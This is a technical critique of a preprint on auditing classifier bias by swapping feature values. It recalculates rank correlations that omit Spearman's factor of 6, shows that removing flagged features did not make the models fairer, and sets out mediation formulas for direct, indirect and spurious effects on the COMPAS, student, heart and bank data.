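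All four classifiers were logistic regressions. Openja and colleagues removed highly correlated features, then used ten-fold cross-validation with swap ratios of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% and a distortion limit of 0.2.

COMPAS is a commercial program that judges and parole officers in Florida use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Openja and colleagues dropped its score from the data as a correlated feature and trained their own classifier, a logistic regression, on race, sex, age, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. Any result about race therefore describes their classifier, not COMPAS.

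The heart disease classifier was right for 84% of patients, the student and bank client classifiers for about 68% of people, and the defendant classifier for only 60%. Swapping data values can still show which features a classifier responds to when it is inaccurate.

Nobody knows the true direct and indirect effects in any of these data sets, so the experiments could not show whether the swaps estimate them correctly. Simulated data would have made it possible to check this, because the experimenter chooses the effects. The coefficients of each logistic regression would also have been a useful comparison for the direct effects.

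### The rankings

| Data set | Largest single-swap impacts | Smallest single-swap impacts | Largest total natural impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Plans for higher education, mother's education, absences | Nursery school, parents living together, father's job, sex | Mother's education, sex, health, age |
| Heart | Type of chest pain, number of major vessels, heart scan result | Blood sugar, resting ECG | Heart scan result, age, number of major vessels |
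| COMPAS | Age, sex, degree of charge | Race | Age, sex, race |
| Bank | Call duration, personal loan, housing loan | Age, job, education | Personal loan, call duration, credit in default, age |

On the COMPAS data, a single swap of race changed the predictions less than a swap of any other feature. This is the most striking result, because these data are known for the different rates at which COMPAS wrongly labels Black and white defendants as likely to reoffend.

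Race may rank last partly because of the distance measures, which shrink when a feature divides people evenly. About half the defendants in these data are Black, while about four in five are men. If the two categories for race were Black and everyone else, swapping race would leave the distribution of scores almost unchanged even if the classifier gave race and sex the same weight. But SHAP doesn't have this weakness, and it also ranks race last, so the classifier probably does give race little direct weight. These results don't show how much race affects the score through prior offences.

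It is also unclear which races the program exchanged, because Openja and colleagues mention only that they changed symbols to numbers. If they numbered the six groups in the data alphabetically, splitting at the midpoint would put African-American, Asian and Caucasian defendants in one category and everyone else in the other, so no swap would have changed a defendant's race from Black to white. This problem wouldn't arise if they used just two groups, as many fairness studies do.

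### Why sex rises on the student data

On the student data, sex ranks near the bottom by single swap but second of 23 by double swap when measured with the Hellinger distance. Openja and colleagues take such jumps as evidence of mediation, which here means that sex hardly affects the predicted grade directly but influences other features that do.

A simpler explanation for sex's rank is that it was placed first in the order by hand, which gives it the most pairs to add up. If the number of pairs drives the ranking, other features should also rank roughly where they stand in the order.

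Spearman's rank correlation can test this. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n features whose ranks differ by d,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The preprint prints the double-swap ranks of 17 of the 23 student features. The table renumbers both the order and the ranks from 1 to 17:

| Feature | Place in the order | Double-swap rank (Hellinger) | d² |
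|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Activities | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Mother's education | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Health | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Family support | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Free time | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Father's job | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Paid classes | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Weekend drinking | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Nursery school | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Parents living together | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| School support | 13 | 12 | 1 |
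| Travel time | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Plans for higher education | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Guardian | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Absences | 17 | 16 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 34) / (17 × 288) = 0.96

The correlations for the other distances are similar, at 0.94 for total variation and 0.93 for Wasserstein. The six missing features can't change the correlation much, because their Hellinger ranks must be the six numbers that the printed list skips. However we assign those ranks, the correlation for all 23 features is between 0.88 and 0.96.

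The double swap doesn't measure how mediators respond to a feature, so it can't detect whether the feature affects the outcome through them. This weakens the argument that causal order should partly predict total effects because early causes have more routes to the outcome. The rankings of features late in the order also weaken it. Absences and plans for higher education have two of the largest single-swap impacts, yet they rank 22nd and 21st of 23 by double swap. A feature with a large direct effect shouldn't rank near the bottom because few features come after it.

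Comparing features over the same mediators removes the advantage of having more pairs. The preprint gives the results of six features with each of four mediators: study time, school support, plans for higher education and absences. These are the averages, using total variation and a 50% swap ratio:

| Feature | Place in the order | Average over the same four mediators | Rank by total natural impact |
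|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's education | 4 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Health | 5 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Free time | 7 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Sex | 1 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Age | 2 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Activities | 3 | 0.17 | 5 |

Mother's education and health stay at the top, so their high ranks don't depend only on the order. Sex, age and activities, the first three features in the order, all fall below free time, which ranks eighth by total impact.

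Openja and colleagues acknowledge that the order strongly affects their double-swap results and that a different order would probably change the rankings. They recommend that domain experts choose the order. Repeating the analysis with a few plausible orders would have shown how much the rankings depend on it.

### Rankings that do not match the pairs

The same test gives a different result for the other data sets, because their printed ranks don't match the tables of pairs. Each feature's total natural impact should be the sum of its row in the table of pairs. We can therefore calculate the totals and compare both versions with the order in the main text. The totals here use total variation and a 50% swap ratio:

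| Data set | Correlation of the order with the printed ranks (Hellinger) | Correlation of the order with the totals from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.58 | 0.86 (eight features) |
| COMPAS | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bank | −0.78 | 0.74 |

The totals tend to follow the order, though less closely than on the student data. Five or nine features are too few for a precise estimate. The printed ranks for defendants and bank clients are in the opposite order.

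On the bank data, the printed ranking lists personal loan, call duration, credit in default and age as having the four largest total impacts, but they have the four smallest in the table of pairs. Housing loan has the largest in that table, at 2.13, compared with 0.69 for personal loan. The alternative order in the figure's caption doesn't resolve the conflict, because it puts credit in default last, where the feature would have no mediators, yet the printed ranking puts it third.

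For the defendants, the pairs give totals of 0.75 for age, 0.60 for sex, 0.58 for race, 0.11 for prior offences and zero for the degree of the charge. The written description of the results matches this ranking, but the ranks used in the comparison with SHAP put prior offences second, the degree of the charge third, race fourth and sex last.

The heart data have a similar problem. The number of major vessels is tied for second in the printed ranks, although only one feature comes after it in the order and the table of pairs has no row for it. Sex has the largest total among the rows in that table but is third in the printed ranks.

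The ranks may combine several swap ratios or come from runs with other orders. Until someone recalculates them from the published code, the double-swap rankings for these three data sets are too unreliable to show which features matter most.

### What SHAP measures

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The program starts from the average prediction, reveals the person's feature values one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. The size of each step can depend on which values came before, so SHAP averages over every possible sequence, or approximates that average. The contributions φ₁ to φ_m of the m features then satisfy

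φ₁ + … + φ_m = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The first hiring score is f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m. With equal numbers of women and men, the average score is 0.41. A woman without five years' experience scores 0.2, a difference of −0.21 from the average. SHAP attributes −0.05 of this difference to her sex and −0.16 to her lack of experience. Analysts get one number per feature by averaging the size of its contributions over many people, which gives 0.05 for sex and 0.19 for experience.

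In this form, SHAP takes no account of whether sex influences experience. It describes how the classifier uses each column, as a single swap does, so the two should roughly agree if both work as intended. They can still differ because they treat uneven features in opposite ways. For a two-valued feature that adds b to the score and has a share s of people in one category, the average SHAP contribution is

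2s(1 − s) × |b|

The SHAP measure is largest when the feature divides people evenly. With the same even split, the Wasserstein distance for a single swap is zero if the feature is unrelated to the other inputs. For b = 0.4 and a swap ratio of 50%, an even split gives a SHAP measure of 0.20 and a Wasserstein distance of zero, while a split of 95 to 5 gives a SHAP measure of 0.04 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.18.

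SHAP measures how features change predictions, whether or not the predictions are right, so a feature can have a high SHAP value and make the classifier less accurate. Openja and colleagues instead describe SHAP as showing which features contribute to "predictive performance", which they contrast with bias.

They also report that the average SHAP values rose as they included more rows. An average shouldn't rise just because it covers more rows, so the program may have divided each sum by a fixed number instead of the number of rows included. That would not change how the features rank within a sample.

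### The missing factor of 6

To compare the rankings with SHAP, Openja and colleagues used what they call Spearman's coefficient, but their formula leaves out the 6:

S = 1 − Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correct coefficient is therefore ρ = 6S − 5. Two unrelated rankings score about 0.83 instead of 0, and two exactly opposite ones score about 0.67 instead of −1. Because 0.67 is the lowest possible score, every result looks like strong agreement.

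The error affects the reported numbers as well as the printed formula. The bank data show this most clearly, because the preprint gives all nine ranks:

| Feature | Double-swap rank (Hellinger) | SHAP rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Call duration | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit in default | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Age | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Housing loan | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Balance | 6 | 3 | 9 |
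| Number of calls | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Job | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Education | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 118. The reported figure of 0.836 equals 1 − 118/720, which leaves out the factor of 6. Including it gives 0.02, so the two rankings are essentially unrelated.

The student data confirm the error. For the 17 features with printed ranks, the squared differences between the double-swap and SHAP rankings add up to 1,486. Even if the other six features agreed perfectly, the correlation could not exceed 0.27, far below the reported 0.862.

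These are the reported and corrected values for the Hellinger distance:

| Data set | Single swap and SHAP, reported | Corrected | Double swap and SHAP, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.897 | 0.38 | 0.862 | 0.17 |
| Heart | 0.985 | 0.91 | 0.879 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS | 0.933 | 0.60 | 0.983 | 0.90 |
| Bank | 0.917 | 0.50 | 0.836 | 0.02 |

The figures for the heart data are converted from the reported values. They can't be checked against the individual ranks because the printed list ranks two features second and none eighth, and it produces a different result from the one reported.

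The journal's page for the article by Openja and colleagues shows no correction, and neither does the record at their university, Polytechnique Montréal, which was last updated in October 2026. The values above come from the 2023 preprint, so anyone citing the journal's agreement figures should check whether those figures include the missing factor.

### Which conclusions survive

The correction weakens the claim that single swaps can explain a model's important features in much the same way as SHAP. The claim holds for the heart data, where the corrected correlations are between 0.91 and 0.94 for all four distances, but for the student data they are only about 0.4.

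The result depends heavily on the distance for the defendants and bank clients. The corrected single-swap correlations range from 0.10 to 0.70 for the defendants and from 0.12 to 0.55 for the bank clients. Openja and colleagues report high consistency across their distances, but their formula understates the differences between correlations by a factor of six.

On the COMPAS data, the paper concludes that the features with the largest total natural impacts are also the most important to the model. The corrected correlation with SHAP, 0.90, seems to support this, though with only five features, two random rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. The larger problem is that the printed ranks conflict with the pairs. If we rank the features by their totals from the pairs instead, the correlation falls to 0.20.

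The correction strengthens another of the paper's conclusions, that a feature's importance differs from its total natural impact. On the student, heart and bank data, the double-swap rankings have little in common with SHAP's. The paper reported similarity values of 0.82 to 0.88, but the corrected values run from −0.07 to 0.30.

This difference need not come from mediation, though. On the student data, the four features whose double-swap and SHAP ranks differ most are absences, sex, plans for higher education and activities:

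| Feature | Place in the order | Double-swap rank (Hellinger) | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Activities | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| Plans for higher education | 21 | 21 | 4 |
| Absences | 23 | 22 | 2 |

Sex and activities come early in the order and the other two features come late, so the order alone could produce these gaps, even if no feature influenced any other. Openja and colleagues still labelled sex and activities "more biased, yet less important" and absences "less biased, yet more important", and used these labels to choose which features to remove from the classifier.

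## Does removing the flagged features make a model fairer?

The experiments don't show that removing the flagged features makes a model fairer. Openja and colleagues removed 19 features, one at a time, from their four classifiers, and no removal produced a statistically significant gain in fairness. They still conclude that removing features with a high impact and little importance can make a model fairer, partly because they ranked the options with a score that barely depends on fairness.

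### The removal test

Of the features they had labelled, Openja and colleagues expected the best to delete would be those with high double-swap impact and low SHAP importance, such as sex and activities in the student data. They also deleted features that were high on both measures, such as mother's education, and features with low impact but high importance, such as absences. In the COMPAS data, only age clearly fitted a label, so they tried removing each of the five features.

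Outside the COMPAS data, the experiments included no feature that was low in both importance and impact. Deleting an unimportant feature should change little whatever its impact, so these experiments can't show whether the impact label adds anything.

After each deletion they retrained the classifier and compared it with the original on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, and F1 combines the two. They also used five measures of fairness:

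| Measure | Definition | Value if two groups fare equally |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Gap between the groups in the share who get the favourable prediction | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | One group's share divided by the other's | 1 |
| False-positive rate difference | Gap between the groups in the share of actual negatives predicted positive | 0 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the gaps in false-positive rate and recall | 0 |
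| False-alarm rate | Share of all actual negatives predicted positive | Does not compare groups |

The false-alarm rate covers the whole test set, so it does not measure differences between groups. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) classes it as a performance measure.

Openja and colleagues repeated the fairness comparison for every remaining feature. After deleting mother's education, for example, they compared girls with boys, younger with older students, and so on for 22 features. They counted a deletion as a win if fairness improved with a p-value below 0.05 and the improvement wasn't negligible.

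The fairness tests did not group people by the deleted feature. Once sex was removed, fairness was measured across the 22 other features but not between girls and boys, the gap most people would want to close by removing sex. The same is true of race in the COMPAS data. An analyst can remove a column from the training data and still use it to check the results.

### No wins and many losses

These are the fairness results without any other bias mitigation:

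| Data set | Features removed | Wins | Ties | Losses | Most losses for one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5 | 0 | 74 | 36 | Health, 11 of 22 |
| Heart | 5 | 0 | 40 | 15 | Number of major vessels, 7 of 11 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 0 | 13 | 7 | Sex, prior offences and degree of charge, 2 of 4 each |
| Bank | 4 | 0 | 28 | 4 | Call duration, 4 of 8 |

Removing mother's education gave 12 ties and 10 losses. Removing sex, one of the features flagged as a good candidate for deletion, gave 14 ties and 8 losses. Removing activities gave the best result on the student data, with 21 ties and 1 loss.

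Openja and colleagues call removing the activities feature from the student data a much better option than the others, though they acknowledge that "the results are not statistically significant". Removing it raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.0%. The parity gap narrowed in three of the six groupings they report and widened in the other three, never by more than 0.012. Changes this small are about what one would expect from deleting a column that the classifier barely used.

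The ties are weak evidence that removing a feature is harmless. Removing call duration from the bank data cut accuracy from 68.5% to 51.9%, yet all eight performance comparisons count as ties. A test that does not detect a drop of almost 17 percentage points could easily miss a moderate change in fairness.

### Removing age from the COMPAS data

Deleting age made the COMPAS classifier less accurate and widened the gap between racial groups, but this option still ranked first:

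| Measure, with groups defined by race | All five features | Without age |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.35% | 57.46% |
| Precision | 62.55% | 58.69% |
| Recall | 69.63% | 77.10% |
| F1 | 65.81% | 66.41% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| False-positive rate difference | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Combined score | 256.59 | 257.45 |

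Dividing the parity difference by one minus the ratio gives the favoured group's share of positive predictions. This share rose from 78% with all five features to 100% without age, while the other group's share rose only from 53% to 58%. Without age, the classifier was therefore giving everyone in the favoured racial category a positive prediction, which raised both recall and false alarms.

The positive prediction is probably that a defendant will not reoffend, since *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a toolkit for measuring bias, treats this as the favourable outcome in the COMPAS data. If so, a false alarm is a defendant who reoffended after the classifier predicted they would not.

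Some gaps widened, but the parity difference between men and women fell from 0.41 to 0.34. Openja and colleagues write that the fairness measures also improved for race and prior offences, but their figures contradict this. A few lines later, they conclude that removing age harms the model.

The paper's average odds differences also look wrong. For race, it reports 0.03 with all five features. But the false-positive gap is 0.28 and the parity gap is 0.26, so the recall gap must be similar in size and in the same direction, and the average should be around 0.25. Subtracting one gap from the other instead of adding them would produce the reported value. Without age, the paper reports 0.06, but the correct figure is probably about 0.42.

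### Why the worse model ranked first

The combined score adds the four performance measures and subtracts the five fairness measures. The performance measures are percentages, while the fairness measures are fractions or ratios. For the original student classifier, the performance measures add about 233 points and the fairness measures subtract less than 2. A one-point rise in recall therefore outweighs an increase in the parity gap from 0 to 0.9.

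In COMPAS, deleting age raised the performance total by 1.32 points because the gain of 7.5 in recall outweighed the losses in accuracy and precision. The fairness penalty grew by only 0.45, so the score went up.

A useless classifier that predicts "positive" for everyone would get an even higher combined score. The reported precision, recall and false-alarm rate imply that about 55% of the defendants belong to the positive class, so this classifier would have 100% recall, about 55% accuracy and precision, and an F1 of 71%. Its combined score would be about 279, well above that of any of the real classifiers.

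The score also counts a lower disparate impact ratio as better, although a ratio of 1 means equality. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by reporting the ratio's distance from 1. In the bank data, with clients grouped by balance, deleting call duration lowered the ratio from 0.129 to 0. One group then got no favourable predictions, but the score counted the change as an improvement on that measure.

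Putting performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and using the ratio's distance from 1 reverses the COMPAS ranking for race. The original classifier then scores 1.17, the one without sex 0.96 and the one without age 0.55. Even a corrected total would hide the trade-off between accuracy and the racial gap, so an auditor deciding whether to delete age needs to see the two separately.

### Deletion combined with bias mitigation

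Openja and colleagues also tried deletion together with three methods that change the training data:

- Fair-SMOTE, from Chakraborty and colleagues, removes labels it identifies as biased and adds synthetic examples to balance the groups and outcomes.
- Reweighing gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated.
- LTDD uses linear regression to remove the part of each other feature that the sensitive feature predicts.

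These runs produced many wins, and Openja and colleagues conclude that deleting features with high impact and high importance helps if mitigation follows. However, each win compares a mitigated classifier with an unmitigated one trained on the same features. It measures the effect of mitigation, and the original feature set wins about as often:

| Student data | Wins with Fair-SMOTE | Wins with LTDD |
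|---|---|---|
| All features | 58 of 207 (28%) | 57 of 207 (28%) |
| Without mother's education | 67 of 198 (34%) | 44 of 198 (22%) |
| Without sex | 55 of 198 (28%) | 57 of 198 (29%) |

Isolating the effect of removing a feature requires using the same mitigation method with and without it. Under Fair-SMOTE, removing mother's education narrowed the parity gap between girls and boys from 0.15 to 0.10 but widened the gap between students with and without family support from 0.06 to 0.11. The preprint reports no significance test for either change.

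The win counts have other problems. On the heart data, Fair-SMOTE with age as the sensitive feature lowered accuracy from 84% to 71% and raised the false-alarm rate from 0.12 to 0.42, but the summary lists no losses on either measure. The LTDD results for heart patients are identical to the Fair-SMOTE results in all nine rows where a feature was removed, so at least one set must be a copying error. For COMPAS, the text reports a significant improvement after mitigation but gives no figures.

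### How a deleted feature's influence survives

Deleting a feature, unlike swapping its values, involves retraining the classifier. Retraining can move some of the deleted feature's weight to its proxies, the remaining features that help predict it.

Take the first hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m, with equal numbers of women and men. Men score 0.18 higher on average, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.08 comes through experience. Now add a column for whether an applicant's first name is usually a man's. It matches the applicant's sex 95% of the time and is unrelated to experience among people of the same sex. The original score ignores it. Suppose the employer deletes sex and fits a new linear score to the same outcomes by least squares:

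| Columns available | Weight on sex | Weight on name | Weight on experience | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, name, experience | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.180 |
| Experience only | – | – | 0.421 | 0.084 |
| Name and experience | – | 0.089 | 0.404 | 0.161 |

With only experience left, the direct effect of sex disappears and the weight on experience rises slightly. If the name column stays, it takes over most of the weight that sex had. In this example the new gap is

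0.08 + 0.1 × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in sex that the remaining columns explain, here 4% without names and 81% with them. Swapping names in the original classifier would have shown no impact at all, so the swaps can't warn an analyst which column will take over.

Deleting a feature can also create a gap in average scores between groups that previously had none. The employer looking for trainees used the score 0.6 + 0.1x − 0.5m, where x is sex and m is experience. The advantage of being male exactly offset the penalty for men's greater experience. With sex deleted, men score about 0.096 lower than women on average.

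Combinations of features can act as proxies too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender. In the experiments in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), separate classifiers used proxies in the other columns to predict sensitive features. Deleting gender and race did not make the original task's predictions fairer.

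### Results on other data

Removing features has had mixed results in other studies. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), removing gender from US census data left the disparate impact and accuracy of income predictions almost unchanged. Across the four policy problems in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), removing the sensitive attribute reduced disparities somewhat in education crowdfunding and student outcomes, had no effect in housing safety, and made predictions about inmates' mental health somewhat less fair.

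*Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) provides the strongest evidence for removing features. Removing age, gender or race often reduced the variation in performance between groups by 10% to 30%, and sometimes by more than 60%, with little loss of performance.

Deleting a feature also discards information, which can hurt predictions for one group more than another. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) treats omitting a feature as nearly the same as adding very heavy noise to it. On one data set, noisier features increased one group's prediction errors relative to the other's. *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (2021) reports that adding features improved fairness by 38% on average.

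There is probably no general rule for deciding, from a single feature alone, whether removing it makes a model fairer. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that a feature's effect on fairness generally can't be determined without considering all the other features, even if the feature is uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Fairness here means equalized odds, where the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same across groups.

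### What a fair test would compare

A better experiment would choose the groups and fairness measures beforehand and keep each person's group label for evaluation, even if the classifier is trained without that column. It would compare classifiers with and without the feature on the same data splits, using the same mitigation method. The rank-sum test in the swapping study treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models split by split would remove the variation caused by some splits being harder than others.

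*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) follows a similar procedure. It retrains the model without each feature, recalculates a fairness score based on how errors are distributed between groups, and uses a permutation test to check whether the remaining disparity could be due to chance. Removing a feature can therefore improve the score and still leave a significant disparity.

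The experiment also needs controls to test the swapping method itself. For every flagged feature, the analyst could delete an unflagged one of similar SHAP importance and compare the changes in fairness. If both deletions had the same effect, the flag would not help the analyst choose what to remove. Deleting features in groups would also matter, because Openja and colleagues removed only one at a time and a proxy can replace the missing column.

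Removing every proxy can make a model less accurate, because a feature such as experience may predict both sex and job performance. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes this problem in regulated lending, where companies typically drop the features they identify as proxies. It proposes testing whether particular values of a feature reveal a person's demographic group, then reducing that risk while keeping the rest of the feature's predictive value.

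## How can the effects be estimated by modelling the mediators?

An analyst can estimate both effects by modelling how the mediators respond to the feature, drawing mediator values from that model, and running the classifier on them. This avoids the double swap's flipped mediator values. But the analyst has to know what confounds the feature and its mediators, and querying the classifier can't reveal that.

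### The mediation formula

Let M stand for all the mediators together, and Z for the confounders and any other inputs that the feature doesn't influence. The classifier's prediction is f(x, m, z). *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* gives a version of the mediation formula that adjusts for confounders and estimates the outcome from data. With a known classifier, f takes the place of the estimated outcome:

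NDE = Σ_z Σ_m [f(1, m, z) − f(0, m, z)] × P(m | x = 0, z) × P(z)

NIE = Σ_z Σ_m f(0, m, z) × [P(m | x = 1, z) − P(m | x = 0, z)] × P(z)

Here P(m | x = 0, z) is the share of people with x = 0 and background z who have mediator value m.

The first hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m, has no confounders, so z drops out. A woman scores 0.2 without experience and 0.6 with it, and men are 20 percentage points more likely to have experience. The NIE is therefore 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08, as before.

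### From formula to procedure

With many mediators, or mediators that take many values, simulation is easier than summing over every combination:

1. Draw the causal graph. Sort the classifier's other inputs into those the feature influences and those it doesn't, and add any confounders that the classifier doesn't use.
2. Fit a model that predicts the distribution of the mediators from x and z. If there are several mediators, the model has to reproduce how they vary together.
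3. Keep each person's z and draw two sets of mediator values from the model, M(0) with x set to 0 and M(1) with x set to 1.
4. Query the classifier for f(0, M(0), z), f(1, M(0), z), f(0, M(1), z) and f(1, M(1), z).
5. Average each of the four over people and over repeated draws. Subtracting the average of f(0, M(0), z) from the other three averages gives the NDE, the NIE and the total effect, in that order.
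6. Bootstrap the result. Resample the people with replacement, refit the mediator model and repeat the calculation several hundred times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval.

The draws in step 3 matter because using the mediator model's average prediction instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the employer interviews only applicants who score above 0.65. Half the men have experience and score 0.7, so half the men get an interview. If the analyst gave every man the average experience of 0.5, they would all score 0.5 and none would get an interview.

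Errors in the mediator model cause errors in the estimated indirect effect. If the model estimated the men's rate of experience as 45% instead of 50%, the estimated NIE would fall from 0.08 to 0.06. The bootstrap would not reveal this error if the model repeated it in every resample, and it can't reveal a mistake in the causal graph.

### When age is a confounder

Suppose an occupation has gone from mostly male to mostly female. Half the applicants are older (Z = 1) and half are younger (Z = 0). Men make up 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger one. Experience depends on both sex and age:

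P(m = 1) = 0.2 + 0.2x + 0.3Z

| | Women with experience | Men with experience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Older applicants | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Adjusted for age | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Not adjusted for age | 26% | 64% | 38 points |

Being male raises the chance of having experience by 20 percentage points at either age. With the first hiring score, the true NIE is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. An analyst who ignores age would compare 64% with 26% and get 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.152, almost twice as much. The extra 0.072 comes from the men being older on average, not from the effect of sex on experience.

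Age and sex are associated among applicants, so the analyst has to adjust for age as they would for a common cause, even though age doesn't determine anyone's sex.

The formula weights the age groups by their share of all applicants. An analyst who cares only about the women who applied would weight them by their share of the women instead. This doesn't change the effects above, but it matters for the second hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.2m + 0.2xm. With that score, the NDE is 0.17 for all applicants and about 0.15 for the women, who are younger and have less experience.

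### Which assumptions a known classifier relaxes

*When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) lists the standard assumptions for estimating natural effects. Among people with the same measured background, nothing unmeasured may influence any two of the feature, the mediators and the outcome. The mediator value a person would have at x = 0 must also be independent of the outcome they would have at x = 1 with any given mediator value (the cross-world assumption).

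If the outcome is the classifier's own prediction, only part of this list still matters:

| Unmeasured cause of both | Effect on a prediction | Effect on a real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator and real-world outcome | No bias | Bias |
| Feature and real-world outcome | No bias | Bias |
| Feature and mediator | Bias | Bias |

Motivation, for example, might help people gain experience and also make them better at the job. An analyst studying job performance would then attribute some of motivation's effect to experience. But motivation isn't an input to the hiring score, so a woman with experience scores 0.6 whether or not she is motivated. The analyst can therefore measure the effect of experience on the score by querying f, without bias from motivation.

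A hidden cause of both the feature and the mediator still biases the estimate. Without an age column in the data, the analyst could not correct 0.152 to 0.08, however many queries they made.

The cross-world assumption holds automatically if M and Z together include all the classifier's other inputs. In that case, f(1, m, z) is the same number for everyone with the same z, so it is independent of any other variable.

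For every background, the data must also include people with each value of the feature, a condition called positivity. If all the older applicants were men, the data could not show how much experience older women would have. The mediator model would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from the younger women.

### Drawing mediators from a group

For the interventional effects mentioned earlier, let G(a) be a random draw from the mediator values that people with the same background would have if the feature were a. Then

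interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]

Researchers use these effects because they don't require the cross-world assumption. This helps when the feature influences another variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, because the natural effects then can't generally be identified from data. For a known classifier whose mediators form a single block, the direct effect is the same under both definitions. The indirect effects are also the same if both definitions hold the feature at the same value, because everyone with the same z and the same mediator values gets the same prediction.

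For real outcomes, the two kinds of effect can differ a lot. If the feature is randomised and the mediator has two values, Yu, Ge and Elwert show that

natural indirect effect − interventional indirect effect = Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))

Here the natural indirect effect also holds the feature at 1. The covariance is positive if the people whose mediator responds most to the feature are also those for whom the mediator matters most.

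In their example, the feature changes the mediator for half the population, but the mediator doesn't affect the outcome for those people. For the other half, the mediator affects the outcome, but the feature doesn't change the mediator. The feature therefore affects nobody through the mediator, so the natural indirect effect is zero. The interventional effect is ½ × ½ = ¼, because random draws give some people in the second half mediator values that the feature would never have given them. In a simulation, varying a single interaction was enough to give the two indirect effects opposite signs.

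Yu, Ge and Elwert also devised a test. The natural effects add up to the total effect, so if the interventional effects have a different sum, at least one of them must differ from its natural counterpart. They applied the test to a US trial that randomly offered families vouchers to move out of poor neighbourhoods. The mediators were neighbourhood poverty and the number of moves, and the outcome was a mental health score. The estimated total effect was 0.084, and the interventional effects added up to 0.002. They call these estimates purely illustrative because they lacked the restricted data that earlier analyses had used. They also cite a review of 16 applied studies of interventional effects, all of which blurred the distinction between interventional and natural effects when interpreting their results.

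### Adding a spurious component

Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a template that sorts variables into a protected feature, confounders, mediators and an outcome. It allows the protected feature and the confounders to be associated without specifying the cause, and it doesn't require a graph of how the variables within each group affect one another. It assumes no hidden confounding between the groups.

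The model divides the raw gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious components, which a comparison of average scores would not separate. In the example with two age groups, men score 0.252 higher than women on average. Of this, 0.10 is direct, 0.08 is indirect and 0.072 is spurious.

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), divide gaps in error rates in the same way. For a classifier that predicts reoffending, the false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend that it flags. In an extreme example, race, prior convictions and a demographic trait always coincide. Three classifiers, which use only race, only convictions and only the demographic trait, then have the same gap in false positive rates. The gap is entirely direct for the first, entirely indirect for the second and entirely spurious for the third.

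Reducing an error gap can therefore increase direct discrimination. In simulated data, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier to halve the gap, from 0.476 to 0.238. The gap's direct component rose from 0.381 to 0.620, and other components offset the increase. When they constrained each component separately, the gap was again 0.238, but the direct component fell to 0.191. Accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.4% for the unconstrained classifier.

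Knowing the classifier makes effects easier to estimate, but effects on error rates remain harder because they also depend on who actually reoffends. Prior convictions influence reoffending, so selecting people who didn't reoffend distorts the relationship between race and convictions. Zhang and Bareinboim's formulas therefore don't apply to a COMPAS classifier that uses convictions, and they dropped that column to estimate the direct component. With convictions removed, the direct component had a magnitude of 0.066 for a classifier trained without fairness constraints. Adding constraints reduced it to 0.001, and the constrained classifier had an accuracy of 72.1%.

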